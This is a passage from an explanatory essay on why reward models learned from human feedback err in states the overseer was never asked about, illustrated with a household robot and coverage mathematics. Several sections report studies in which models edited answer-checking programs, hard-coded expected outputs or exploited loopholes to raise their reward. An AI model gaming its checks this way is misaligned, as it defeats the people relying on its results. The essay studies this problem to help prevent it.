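# Reward errors in states the overseer was never asked about

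## How a reward is learned by asking an overseer

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Reward is a number that scores the agent's behaviour. In a video game, the score counter supplies it, but for most work that people want done, nobody can write a formula for it. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the examples of a household robot and a car in a busy city. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person, the overseer, instead judges samples of the agent's behaviour. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements, and the agent trains on the predictions. Kaufmann and colleagues trace the method to two groups that independently introduced it in 2011 as preference-based reinforcement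 learning.

A reward model scores any behaviour, including behaviour unlike anything the overseer has judged. The overseer judges only the samples they are shown, so if the agent later does things that resemble none of those samples, the model's score can be wrong without anyone noticing.

### States, policies and visits

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner works in a flat with a living room, a hall and a study. A state is a full description of one moment, including where the robot is, how much charge it has and what lies on the floor. An action is something the robot can do in a state, such as driving forward or switching on the suction. The robot's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run from the charging dock and back, and a segment, or clip, is a short continuous part of a trajectory. The return of a trajectory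 is the sum of its rewards. Many formulations also discount later rewards, but this doesn't affect the argument here. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

Policies differ in where they take the robot. Suppose the current one spends 70% of its time in the living room, 29% in the hall and 1% in the study. Those shares, worked out state by state, are its visitation distribution. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, use the same quantity as a count: $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected number of times per trajectory that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. Expected return is then the reward $R$ weighted by visits, an identity on which *Correlated Proxies* (2024) also relies:

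$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a} d^{\pi}(s,a)\,R(s,a)$$

An error in the reward therefore affects a policy's average reward in proportion to how often the policy visits the states where the error occurs. If the learned reward is 10 points too high everywhere in the study, and the current policy spends 1% of its time there, the error inflates that policy's average reward by 0.1 points per step, which is easy to miss. The same error would inflate the average reward of a policy that spent 80% of its time in the study by 8 points per step.

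The true reward is the score the overseer would give if asked and fully informed. A proxy reward is any stand-in for it, such as a learned reward model or a handwritten formula. Regret is the true return of the best policy minus the true return of the policy in use. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, which occurs when optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance under the true reward. For example, a robot whose proxy reward counts objects removed from the floor is hacking its reward if it goes into the study and swallows a half-finished jigsaw.

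### Comparing clips

The loop that most later work follows comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Three processes run side by side:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the predicted reward.
2. The system picks pairs of clips from the resulting trajectories and shows them to the overseer, who marks one as better, marks them as equal, or declines to compare them.
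3. The reward model, a neural network, adjusts to fit all the answers so far, and its new predictions go back to the policy.

The clips last one or two seconds, and the contractors who served as overseers took three to five seconds on average to compare a pair. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, in less than an hour, although nobody had a formula for scoring a backflip. The method is meant to need little human feedback. In these experiments people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the reward model alone scored the rest.

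Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to compare consistently than to give consistent scores. To get from comparisons to numbers they used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that works much like the Elo ratings of chess players. If $R(A)$ is the total predicted reward along clip $A$, the probability that the overseer prefers $A$ to $B$ is

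$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)}+e^{R(B)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives about 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Training adjusts the network to make the overseer's actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. Each comparison adds a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the predicted probability of the overseer's choice. With a predicted difference of 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the overseer picked the higher-scoring clip and 1.31 if the overseer picked the other. Because people make mistakes, the 2017 system also assumed that one answer in ten was random.

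The total penalty is a sum over the clips the overseer compared, so a state that appears in none of them adds no term. The reward model still assigns that state a reward, which it extrapolates from the states that do appear.

A reward model learns more from some pairs of clips than from others. To find the more informative pairs, Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models, usually three, each on a different random resample of the same answers. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they meant to show and kept those on which the models' predictions varied most. They called this spread, known as ensemble disagreement, a crude approximation of uncertainty, and selecting pairs by it made performance worse on some tasks. The method ranks only clips that the policy has already produced, so it cannot select a clip of a room the robot has never entered.

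That limit applies to the whole loop, because the policy in training supplies the clips and so determines what the overseer sees. Of a hundred clips from the vacuum cleaner, about one would show the study. Early in training the policy acts at random, so the clips show varied, aimless behaviour. As it improves, they narrow to what it has learned to do. The overseer's answers shape the reward model, which steers the policy, which produces the next clips. If the reward model underrates a room early on, the room drops out of the clips and the overseer loses the chance to correct the error. The 2017 system also asked fewer questions per step as training went on, so behaviour that the agent learned late got less supervision. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, most later work likewise takes its queries straight from the stored trajectories. They list sending the agent somewhere to get a better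 question as a direction for research.

### The same loop with language models

For a chatbot, the state is a prompt and the action is a whole response. Zhu and colleagues treat this as a contextual bandit, a problem with one choice, one score and no later state. The overseer compares responses to the same prompt.

The best-known method comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate answers that people had written. They then had people rank sampled responses to about 33,000 prompts, fitted a reward model to the rankings, and used reinforcement learning to train the imitating model against that reward model. The ranking and training steps can be repeated, but Ouyang and colleagues report that most of their comparisons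 came from the imitating models and only some from the models in reinforcement learning. The reward model was therefore fitted mostly to responses from before reinforcement learning, but it had to score the responses produced during it.

Theorists call RLHF offline when the responses the overseer compares come from a fixed starting policy, and online when they come from the current policy. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) compares formal versions of the two. The reward model has no influence on its own data in the offline version, while the online version takes each round's responses from the latest policy. Both draw prompts from the same fixed distribution, so going online shows the overseer new responses but no new kinds of prompt. Much practice falls between the two. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues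 (2020) repeatedly sent large batches of comparisons to their labelers and retrained on everything collected so far.

Language-model training usually adds a brake. Stiennon and colleagues gave the policy the reward

$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{0}(y\mid x)}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\pi_0$ is the model it started from. With $\beta=0.1$, a response that training has made twenty times more likely than before loses 0.3 points. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, hence the name KL penalty. Stiennon and colleagues give it two purposes: to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model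 saw in training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still justifies it by the risk that the policy exploits the reward model's errors. The penalty leaves those errors where they are and makes them expensive to reach.

### The argument in four premises

The argument that reward errors will concentrate in states the overseer was never asked about has four premises. If all four are true, a reward model can be badly wrong about states that matter while the metrics its developers monitor look good.

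1. Queries come from states that some policy visits. In games and robotics this is usually the policy in training, and for chatbots it is often the model that training started from. A state can escape the queries because the policy seldom reaches it, because the training environment does not contain it, or because only a more capable policy will get there. Nothing in the mathematics forces developers to collect queries this way, and most proposed remedies start by changing it.

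2. Answers about those states leave the reward elsewhere undetermined. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that several reward functions often fit the data equally well even when the data are infinite. Some of this freedom is harmless. Adding an amount that depends only on the prompt, as *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) points out, predicts the same preferences, and it leaves the best response to each prompt unchanged. The vacuum cleaner's case is worse. "Remove dirt" and "remove objects" agree on every clip from a living room where the only loose objects are crumbs, and they part company over the jigsaw. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, produced the effect in a simulated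 world of two rooms. The policy mostly stayed in one room, the reward for the other was "largely unconstrained by the data", and single neural networks gave spuriously high rewards there. Undetermined does not mean wrong, however. The reward model of Stiennon and colleagues, which had learned from summaries of Reddit posts, generalised to new datasets.

3. Optimisation moves the policy elsewhere. It moves in a particular direction, too, since training seeks out high predicted reward and so favours places where the prediction errs upwards. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, put the matter formally. Let $\theta^{\circ}$ be the reward model that best fits comparisons from the starting policy, and $\theta^{*}$ the one that would best fit comparisons from the current policy. On the current policy's responses,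 the error of $\theta^{\circ}$ is at least as large as that of $\theta^{*}$, and the two are typically equal only at the first step of training. Unlimited comparisons from the starting policy do not close the gap. The result assumes that no reward model of the chosen form can match the overseer exactly, which is a safe assumption about people but is still an assumption. Christiano and colleagues saw a practical case in the video game Pong. When they collected all the comparisons at the start, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score any, and played extremely long, repetitive volleys.

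4. The usual checks do not look there. A common test of a reward model is its accuracy on comparisons that developers held back from training. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's chatbot, the developers held back 1,000 examples from each batch, so the test drew on the same kind of behaviour as the questions. Accuracy of this sort can mislead. In *West-of-N* (2024), further rounds of training on comparisons that the system had generated for itself reduced the gains on held-back human data, yet made the reward model better at picking out the best of many responses from the policy. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of a production chatbot, gives an idea of how far accuracy can fall from one batch to the next. Its reward models agreed with the overseers on about 55–60% of static chat comparisons from batches collected after their training data, and on 50–55% of interactive ones, where guessing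 would give 50%. One model that had trained on the batch in question reached 74% and 67%. Part of that gap may reflect changes in what users liked and not only in what the chatbot did. Developers can also watch the trained policy itself, but it shows them only the states it visits. McKinney and colleagues found that such a policy could behave well on a learned reward that failed to teach the same behaviour to a new agent starting from scratch.

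## Rare, novel and later-reachable states

The overseer may never be asked about a state because it is rare, novel or reachable only later, and each case calls for a different remedy. Asking more questions works for states that the current policy visits, even if seldom, but does nothing for states that the training environment does not contain.

A household robot learns its work in one house, where an overseer rates clips of what it does. The family heats nearly everything in a microwave, so the robot seldom stands at a lit stove. The house has no animals, but the robot will later work in a second house, where a fish tank has a pump that runs all night. The training house also has a locked workshop, which the robot can't enter yet because it can't turn a key. After more training it will be able to, and inside it will find a half-glued chair that nobody should move.

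| Kind of state | Example | Chance that a clip of the current policy shows it | What would bring it before the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | The lit stove | Above zero, but too small for the number of queries | More clips, or a search for unusual ones |
| Novel | The fish tank | Exactly zero, whatever the policy | A different environment, real or imagined |
| Later-reachable | The workshop | Near zero now, high for some later policy | New queries as the policy changes, or a way to get there early |

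The definitions need a rule for when two states count as the same kind, because no two moments are identical in every detail and so, taken literally, every state is new. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) faces the same problem with failures found in testing, and leaves the rule to the tester. Two failures may count as the same if they fall under one heading in a fixed list, if one existing fix would deal with both, or if they are close on some numerical measure of similarity. For reward errors, the natural rule is that two states are of the same kind if an answer about either would settle the reward of both. That depends on how the reward model generalises, so in practice people have to guess which states are of the same kind.

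### Rare: the lit stove

Suppose that each clip covers one episode, an evening's work, and that one evening in 10,000 involves the lit stove. If the overseer rates 5,000 evenings picked at random, the chance that none of them shows it is

$$(1-0.0001)^{5000}\approx 0.61$$

If the stove appears in one clip in 10,000, an overseer would need about 30,000 random clips for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Christiano and colleagues asked people 5,500 questions per Atari game, each comparing two clips. A random sample of 11,000 clips would still miss an event that rare a third of the time. Software testers know the same problem. According to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), seeing a failure that occurs on one input in ten thousand may take many thousands of runs, and estimating its frequency may take many more.

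Deployment is a much larger sample. Over a million evenings in customers' homes, the robot would encounter the lit stove about 100 times, even if it never sought it out. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the same imbalance for chatbots, where test sets hold hundreds to thousands of queries and deployed models process billions a day.

The figure of 100 assumes that training doesn't change the robot's habits, but changing them is the purpose of training. The learning algorithm also trains on far more evenings than the overseer rates. If the overseer rates 1% of evenings, the 5,000 rated evenings are drawn from 500,000, of which about 50 involve the stove. If the reward model wrongly gives a high score to leaving a pan on the flame, the learning algorithm has had about 50 chances to reinforce that behavior, even though the overseer has probably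 never seen it.

The KL penalty, which charges the policy for departing from its starting point, slows this down less than one might expect. In the simplest case the robot chooses a whole evening at once, and the best policy under the penalty gives each evening its old probability multiplied by $e^{R/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here $R$ is the predicted reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. If stove evenings score $\Delta$ points more than all others, and $p_0$ and $p$ are their probabilities before and after training, then

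$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

With $p_0=0.0001$ and $\beta=0.1$, an error of half a point raises the share of stove evenings to 1.5%, an error of one point raises it to 69%, and an error of one and a half points raises it to 99.7%. The error needed to reach a given share grows only with the logarithm of the initial rarity, so a modest error is enough to turn a one-in-10,000 visit into one that happens nearly every evening.

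Experiments on language models show jumps of this size. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, gave models an arithmetic puzzle together with the program that checks the answer, which the models could edit. They first fine-tuned the models on about 15,600 worked examples, 1.2% of which cheated. The models' cheating rate was near zero when reinforcement learning began, but several learned to cheat within 100 steps, and one ended with a rate above 96%. Of eight models that skipped the fine-tuning, only two learned to cheat, and one of the larger models hardly cheated even after fine-tuning.

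A behaviour's initial frequency is a poor guide to when it takes over. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 training runs on coding problems and noted the first step at which at least half of the attempts exploited a loophole. Some policies that cheated more often at the start took much longer to reach that point. Generating more attempts per problem could bring it forward. Deng and colleagues suggest that this is because more attempts make a rare exploit more likely to turn up and be rewarded. An exploit that occurs once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 1.6% chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts and a 6.2% chance in 64. In one of the two settings, sloppy solutions that passed only the visible tests were fairly common at first and blatant hard-coding of the expected answers was much rarer, but the hard-coding came to dominate. In both settings, the flaw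 was in a checking program rather than in a reward model fitted to an overseer's answers. The results are evidence that optimisation amplifies rare behaviour that a flawed reward favours, but they don't measure how often an overseer would have missed that behaviour.

Sampling can find rare states, and statistics can estimate how much remains unseen. The Good-Turing estimator, published in 1953, estimates the chance that the next sample will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the sample size. If 25 kinds of situation each appeared once in 5,000 clips, the chance that the next clip shows a new kind is about 25/5,000, or 0.5%. Li and colleagues turn this idea into an upper bound that stays valid however often the tester checks it, so testing can stop once the bound is low enough. Jones and colleagues instead measure the probability of a bad output for each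 test query, even when none has occurred, and extrapolate how the largest of these probabilities grows with the number of queries. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse fell within a factor of ten of the true risk.

Such methods estimate how much is unseen, or how often a known kind of failure will occur. They don't pick out the unseen state that would change the reward model's mind about everything else, so to speak, and a single state can do that. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, illustrate it with the trolley problem, the philosophers' puzzle in which a runaway train will hit the people on its track unless someone diverts it onto another. One candidate reward function, the consequentialist's, penalises every person harmed. The other, the deontologist's, forbids diverting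 the train into anyone. With some numbers filled in, they recommend the following:

| People on the current track | People on the other track | Consequentialist reward | Deontologist reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | Divert | Divert |
| 0 | 2 | Stay | Stay |
| 1 | 4 | Stay | Stay |
| 5 | 1 | Divert | Stay |

In the training environment that Reddy and colleagues imagine, situations like those in the top three rows are common and the one in the bottom row is unlikely. One answer about the unlikely situation would distinguish the two rewards, which a million answers about the common ones could not do. Nearly all randomly sampled questions would be about situations where the rewards agree, so Reddy and colleagues built ReQueST, a method that composes cases where the rewards disagree and asks the overseer about them.

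### Novel: the fish tank

The training house has no fish tank, so the probability that a clip from it shows one is zero. The same formula then gives $(1-0)^n=1$ for every $n$, so five billion clips are as certain to miss the tank as 5,000. Training a better policy there, or one that explores more, doesn't help either.

The reward model will still score switching off the fish tank in the second house, even though the overseer was never asked about it. In the training house, every appliance still running at midnight had been forgotten, and the overseer approved whenever the robot switched one off. Those approvals fit "switch off forgotten appliances" and "switch off appliances at midnight" equally well. If the reward model learned the midnight rule, it will reward the robot for switching off the tank, which kills the fish.

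Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, give a similar example from driving. A brake indicator on the dashboard lights up whenever a human driver brakes, and a reward model may learn to reward braking when the indicator is on. Nothing in the data contradicts this as long as the light works in every car. A rare state would eventually break such a coincidence, unless it holds throughout the training environment, in which case only a different environment can break it.

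The methods that help with rare states become less reliable here. Jones and colleagues say a test can miss a failure in deployment because the deployed system receives a different mix of queries or because it receives more of them. Their forecast deals only with the larger number, and it assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Statisticians often correct for a changed mix by giving more weight to the samples that will become more common. Ackermann and colleagues do this with old comparisons, retraining the reward model as the policy changes, and it improved summarisation and chatbot training. But weighting can only adjust answers that somebody has already given, so it can't help with the fish tank, where nobody has given one.

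This leaves designers fairly few options. They can add fish tanks to the training environment or describe one to the overseer. They can also let the robot work under supervision in a few customers' homes and collect queries there, which makes the tank a rare or even a common state instead of a novel one. Jones and colleagues suggest beta tests for the same purpose but note that these do not cover later changes. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which set out a research programme for this kind of training, proposes widening the training distribution until it includes every relevant case, or detecting unfamiliar inputs and deferring to a human operator. It also concedes that a principled solution is unclear. Its section on unacceptable outcomes adds that the agent must learn about unsafe states without visiting them, which makes ordinary exploration unattractive for the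 worst cases.

### Later-reachable: the workshop

The workshop is part of the training house, so the robot's probability of reaching it isn't strictly zero. Somebody might leave the door open, or the robot might jiggle the key by luck. If this happens on one evening in a trillion, the workshop is technically a very rare state, but a 95% chance of seeing it would require about three trillion clips, which is impractical. Once the robot has learned to turn keys, the workshop may appear in one clip in ten, because the probability of reaching it depends on the robot's skill, which rises with training.

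An audit of today's policy therefore provides little evidence about next month's. Li and colleagues prove that the chance of meeting an unseen failure never rises as testing continues, and that it falls to zero in the limit if the set of possible outputs is countable. But the proof applies to a fixed system and a fixed distribution of tasks. A robot that has since learned to open doors is a different system, so testing has to start again.

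An audit can miss a reward error if it takes place too early in training. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model against an AI judge and secretly added a bonus for one irrelevant feature, such as certain words, blessings or self-praise. None of the eight settings showed reward hacking at step 60. In six of them it began between steps 68 and 478. In the other two it never did, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the rarity of the rewarded behaviour in those tasks. Features that tended to accompany good work in the first 60 steps led to hacking sooner than features that tended to accompany bad work. Six cases are not many, but if the pattern holds generally, a model will find a reward error sooner when learning to do the task well also leads it towards the error. One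 feature, a strict text format, spread unusually slowly after its discovery because the model was less able to produce it. When asked outright, the model succeeded only 66% of the time, against 95% or more for the other features.

More skill can also change behaviour abruptly. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of different sizes on nine flawed handwritten rewards, covering traffic control, an epidemic, blood glucose and a video game. In five cases the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and in four of those it fell suddenly at some threshold. One agent drove a car on a motorway slip road and received reward for the average speed of all traffic, although the real aim was short journeys. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road permanently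 so that traffic on the main road flowed freely. The small networks could also have stopped the car, but an overseer watching clips of them would have seen only merging. In another traffic experiment, Pan and colleagues kept the network the same size but let it control acceleration more finely, and the true reward dropped while the flawed reward stayed about level. Similarly, a new gripper could give the household robot access to the workshop just as more training could.

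A policy can start reaching new states even when its weights don't change. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) let language models keep a memory of earlier games as they played a series of text games with a loophole. The models that found the loophole often needed several games to do so, and then almost always used it again. Two of the five models never found it.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues formally that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy reward does worse than one that ignores it, unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. But if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, even a proxy with little information can improve outcomes. A reward can therefore look good in every test of a weak agent and still fail when a more capable agent maximises it.

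Evidence from coding agents points partly the other way. *SpecBench* (2026) compared agents' scores on visible and hidden tests and found a smaller gap for stronger models, although it never reached zero. Pan and colleagues also found a case in which larger agents generally did better on both the flawed reward and the true one. More capable agents are better at both honest work and exploiting errors, and which improves more seems to depend on the task. An old audit is still not enough, because learning which improved more requires judgements of what the new policy does. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) likewise notes that overoptimisation is hard to detect without labelled examples from the regions the policy is exploring.

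### What a coverage gap is not

Suppose the overseer did see the robot at the lit stove and approved because a saucepan hid the flame. The reward model's error about the stove then comes from a wrong answer rather than a coverage gap, and the record of queries will show that the overseer was asked. Repeating the question corrects only errors that vary at random. If one answer in ten is random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, a single comparison misleads 5% of the time, and the majority of three comparisons about 0.7% of the time. If the saucepan always hides the flame, all three answers will be wrong. Rare states are vulnerable to both coverage gaps and wrong answers, because few of them reach the overseer and those that do may have only one answer each.

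Some differences between the reward model and the true reward do no damage. Suppose the model adds 10 points whenever the robot enters the kitchen and subtracts 10 whenever it leaves. Its scores are then wrong at every crossing of the threshold, but over an evening that ends at the charging dock the errors cancel, and the best policy stays the same. The general form is called potential shaping:

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

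Here $s$ and $s'$ are the states before and after action $a$, $\Phi$ is any function that assigns a number to each state, and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. Comparing raw scores would show an error in every kitchen, so the comparison has to use the behaviour that is best under each reward.

That comparison depends on which environments it covers. Michaud and colleagues trained a reward model on a small grid in which an agent earns a point for stepping onto a goal square. They expected the model's output to depend on whether the agent was on the goal. The model had learned to give reward whenever no goal was visible, which is equivalent when there is only one goal and the agent is covering it. On a grid with two goals, its rewards were far from the true ones, but agents trained on them there did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. Michaud and colleagues then imagined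 an object that removes all the goals when the agent touches it. An agent trained on the learned reward would go straight to that object. The learned and true rewards were equivalent for practical purposes on both real grids, but would not be on the imagined one. The trolley's two rewards differ even in their own training environment, although the difference doesn't show until the unlikely case comes up.

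The robot can also behave wrongly when the reward model is correct. In the training house the pans hang beside the stove, and the robot may learn to carry pans to the stove. In the second house they hang in the pantry, but the robot still carries them to the stove, although the reward model rightly gives it nothing for that. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* calls the difference between the reward model and the reward that the agent seems to pursue the reward-result gap, and lists poor exploration and stalled training among its causes. Watching the robot does not show whether the policy or the reward model is at fault, but scoring its behaviour with the reward model does. A low score for the misplaced pans points to the policy, and a high score points to the reward model. If the policy is at fault, further training in the second house may be enough, and there is no need to ask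 the overseer anything.

### Hard cases

A robot can reach a familiar state by an unacceptable route. Suppose it stands in a clean kitchen, exactly as in hundreds of approved clips, but took a short cut through the neighbour's flat on the way and left no trace. If a state describes only the present moment, the overseer has judged this one many times but has never judged the route. More queries can close that gap only if both the clips and the reward model's input include the route. In the Atari experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the reward depended on the last four observations, and a model of that kind cannot penalise anything that happened earlier, whatever the overseer answers. Coverage therefore depends on which inputs the reward model can distinguish.

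Long sequences of familiar steps cause a related problem. Suppose the robot turns the thermostat up by half a degree each evening, a step the overseer has seen and approved. After twenty evenings the house is ten degrees warmer. If the state includes the temperature, this is an ordinary later-reachable state, and a clip from the twentieth evening would reveal the problem. The problem is harder to catch when no single moment looks wrong, as when the robot puts off a repair until the next day, every day for a year. A reward model that adds up scores for separate steps gives the year 365 times the score of one harmless postponement. The overseer has never judged the year as a whole, and clips of one or two seconds can't show it.

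A reward model may happen to be right about a state that the overseer was never asked about. It may never have been trained on an example of a robot dropping a baby, but extrapolating from dropped plates gives the correct sign. The state is still a coverage gap, because the term describes what the overseer's answers support, not whether the model's guess is correct. A count of gaps therefore overstates the harm. Many unqueried states are similar enough to queried ones for the guess to hold, and a policy may never exploit the states where it fails. For example, six of the eight models that Khalifa and colleagues trained without the contaminated examples did not exploit an open loophole. But to find out whether a guess is correct, somebody has to ask the overseer about that state or one similar enough to settle it.

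## How coverage is measured and what its absence costs

The harm a reward error does after training depends on the reward model's average error over the queries and on how much more often the new policy visits the states where the model is wrong than the queries did. An inequality connects these two factors, and most of the theory of coverage refines it.

### The ratio inequality

Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the query distribution, $d^{\pi}(s,a)$ the share of its time that a new policy $\pi$ spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $e(s,a)$ the size of the reward model's error there. Multiplying and dividing each term by $\mu$ gives

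$$\sum_{s,a} d^{\pi}e=\sum_{s,a}\mu\,\frac{d^{\pi}}{\mu}\,e\;\le\;\Big(\max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}}{\mu}\Big)\sum_{s,a}\mu\,e$$

The average error under the new policy is at most the average error over the queries times the largest ratio of the two probabilities.

An average error of 0.001 over the queries could mean an error of 0.001 in every state, in which case no policy has a larger average error. It could also mean an error of 1 in a single state that makes up one query in a thousand. Suppose ordinary states are truly worth 1 and this one is worth 0, but the reward model scores it slightly above 1. A policy trained on those scores will go to that state and stay there. The ratio is 1/0.001, or 1,000, so the inequality allows an average error of 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, and the policy does lose 1 at every step. The bound can't be tightened without knowing where the errors are.

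If the stove was lit in one of every 10,000 queried evenings, a policy that makes the household robot light it every evening has a ratio of 10,000. If the robot's chance of entering the workshop rises from one evening in a trillion to one in ten, the ratio is 100 billion. The fish tank has probability zero among the queries, so the ratio is infinite and the inequality gives no guarantee.

Statistical results usually bound the average squared error rather than the average error. The inequality then takes a slightly different form, in which $C$ is the largest ratio:

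$$\sum_{s,a} d^{\pi}e\;\le\;\sqrt{C\,\sum_{s,a}\mu\,e^{2}}$$

In the example, the average squared error is also 0.001, and the square root of 1,000 × 0.001 is again 1. The largest ratio $C$ is the simplest coverage coefficient. A value of 1 means the policy goes exactly where the queries went.

### One target policy or all of them

A bound on reward error becomes a bound on regret once it covers two policies. Let $\pi^{*}$ be the best policy, $\hat\pi$ the policy that maximises the learned reward, $J$ the true return and $\hat J$ the return according to the reward model. Then

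$$J(\pi^{*})-J(\hat\pi)=\big[J(\pi^{*})-\hat J(\pi^{*})\big]+\big[\hat J(\pi^{*})-\hat J(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat J(\hat\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\big]$$

The middle bracket is never positive, because $\hat\pi$ has the highest learned return of any policy. Regret is therefore at most the amount by which the reward model underrates the best policy plus the amount by which it overrates the trained policy. In the example with the rare state, the reward model scored the best policy correctly, and the whole loss came from overrating the trained policy.

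Nobody knows before training which policy $\hat\pi$ will be. The queries would therefore have to cover every policy that training might produce to guarantee that the last bracket is small, and this takes many queries even in the simplest setting. If the agent chooses once among $K$ options, some option must have a query probability of $1/K$ or less, and the policy that always picks that option has a ratio of at least $K$. So the coefficient for all policies together can't be smaller than the number of options, however the designers choose the queries. If the options are 100-word answers written with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are $10^{400}$ of them.

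Covering one target policy is a much weaker requirement. If the overseer has compared many competent evenings of housework, the data cover a competent policy well, with a coefficient of perhaps 2 or 3, even if nobody has judged an evening that ends in a fire. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes data of this sort, which cover nearly optimal responses well and poor ones badly. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) calls coverage of a single policy the gold standard in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset. But data that cover only good behaviour are enough only if the training method avoids poorly covered behaviour, which ordinary maximisation of the learned reward does not do.

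### Coverage for comparisons

The ratio treats a query as a measurement of the reward in one place. A comparison measures only the difference in reward between two places, so the coefficient for preference data has to be about differences. Liu and colleagues use a definition that they credit to Zhan and colleagues. For a candidate reward $r$, let

$$\delta_r(x,a,b)=\big[r^{*}(x,a)-r^{*}(x,b)\big]-\big[r(x,a)-r(x,b)\big]$$

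be its error about the difference between responses $a$ and $b$ to prompt $x$, where $r^{*}$ is the true reward. The coefficient for a target policy $\pi$ is

$$C(\pi)=\max\left\{0,\;\sup_{r}\frac{\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\;b\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\delta_r(x,a,b)\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[\delta_r(x,a,b)^{2}\big]}}\right\}$$

The numerator is a candidate reward's average error in how much better the target policy is than a baseline policy. The denominator is the typical size of its error on the pairs the overseer compared. The supremum (sup) makes the coefficient the largest such ratio across all candidate rewards. If some candidate matches the true reward on every queried pair but still gives the target policy too low a value, the denominator is zero and the coefficient is infinite.

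The numerator keeps its sign, so only candidate reward functions that underrate the target policy count. A candidate that overrates a good policy will not lead the learner to reject it. The measure includes a baseline because preference data do not determine the overall level of reward. Liu and colleagues suggest the responses that the overseer preferred as a convenient baseline.

They also note that this coefficient never exceeds the largest ratio of probabilities. It can be much smaller, because it counts only the errors that a candidate reward could make. If every candidate treats two behaviours alike, answers about one settle the other, so it doesn't matter that the overseer never saw the second. The formula thus makes precise the rule that two states are of the same kind when an answer about either would settle both.

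Some theorists don't use a reward at all. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, allow cyclic preferences, so that people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can represent such a cycle, so they look for a policy that no rival policy beats on average. Their coverage coefficient is the same ratio of error on the target to error on the data, but it takes the worst case over all rival policies as well as all candidate preference functions. The data must therefore cover more than the target policy alone.

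### Four actions and one unlucky answer

Zhu and colleagues constructed a small example in which a reward model fits almost all of its data as well as possible and still leads to a bad choice. The example has one state and four actions. Each action's reward is a weighted sum of three known features, and the model has to learn the weights.

We can illustrate these numbers with the robot vacuum cleaner. The first feature is 1 when the robot is in the study, where the half-finished jigsaw lies on the floor, and the second is 1 when its suction is on. The third is 0 for every action, and its weight is included only so that the weights add up to zero, as the theory requires. The true weights are [−1, 0.1, 0.9], so being in the study lowers the reward by 1 and suction raises it by 0.1.

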